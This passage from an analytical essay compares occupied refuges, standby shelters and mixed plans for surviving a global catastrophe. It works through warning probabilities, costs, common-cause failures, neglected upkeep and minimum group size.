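The two occupied refuges are best if the chance of usable warning is below about 59 per cent. The mixture is best between 59 and 90 per cent, and the six shelters above that. The best choice therefore depends on the threat, because usable warning is more likely for a nuclear winter than for a stealth pandemic.

A missed alarm is a common-cause failure because it disables every standby shelter at once. If the chance of warning is 75 per cent, each shelter has a 36.75 per cent chance of success on average. Putting that average into the formula for independent backups gives a 94 per cent chance that at least one of six shelters succeeds, but the correct figure is 78 per cent.

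Six shelters cost 900 units and the mixture costs 950. Neither plan leaves enough for another shelter, but the remaining money could pay for a better alarm or more frequent tests.

### Changing the assumptions

#### When the backups can fail together

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that all the occupied refuges share a serious flaw, and a separate 30 per cent chance that all the shelters do. Two occupied refuges then give 55 per cent. The mixture gives 42 per cent without warning and 75 per cent with it, so it is the best plan when the chance of warning is above about 40 per cent. Six shelters are never the best choice, because they reach only 69 per cent even when warning is certain. The possibility of shared flaws therefore strengthens the case for mixing different kinds of backup.

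The 60 per cent chance of carrying on afterwards could also be common to every group, for example if the soil might recover everywhere or nowhere. In that case, adding refuges cannot raise the overall chance above 60 per cent. One occupied refuge gives 54 per cent and two give 59, so the second adds only 5 points at a cost of 500 units. If the government could instead spend that money on seeds, tools and training that raised the chance of carrying on from 60 to 70 per cent, a single refuge would give 63 per cent.

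#### When someone cuts the upkeep

If neglect halves each shelter's chance of success, from 48 to 24 per cent with warning and from 3 to 1.5 per cent without, six shelters still give an 81 per cent chance that at least one succeeds when warning is certain, because having several copies makes up for much of the decay. But with this neglect, the two occupied refuges are the best plan unless the chance of warning is above about 96 per cent.

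That comparison assumes that the occupied refuges keep their funding, but they may be the more obvious target for a cut. If a government closes one of the two after 20 quiet years, the other gives only 54 per cent. Six neglected shelters would do better if the chance of warning were above about 63 per cent. Planners therefore need to consider which budget is more likely to survive, as well as which plan looks best with full funding.

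#### When more people have to survive

If one group turns out to be too small to last alone, at least two backups have to succeed and their people have to find one another. The results change sharply:

| Plan | At least two succeed, without warning | At least two succeed, with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Two occupied refuges | 29% | 29% |
| One occupied refuge and three shelters | 5% | 68% |
| Six shelters | 1% | 87% |

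Six shelters are now the best plan if the chance of warning is above about 33 per cent, and the mixture is never best. A planner who doubts that 150 people are enough would need either larger refuges or many more sites than the first calculation suggested.

The threshold is nearly the same when counting the people who survive. If every site holds 150 people, two occupied refuges save 162 on average. Six shelters save 432 with warning and 27 without, so they save more than the refuges if the chance of warning is above one third. Even if all six shelters worked, they would hold only 900 people. A government that wants to save millions would do far better to spend the money on food production or respirators, and should judge refuges only by whether they keep humanity going.
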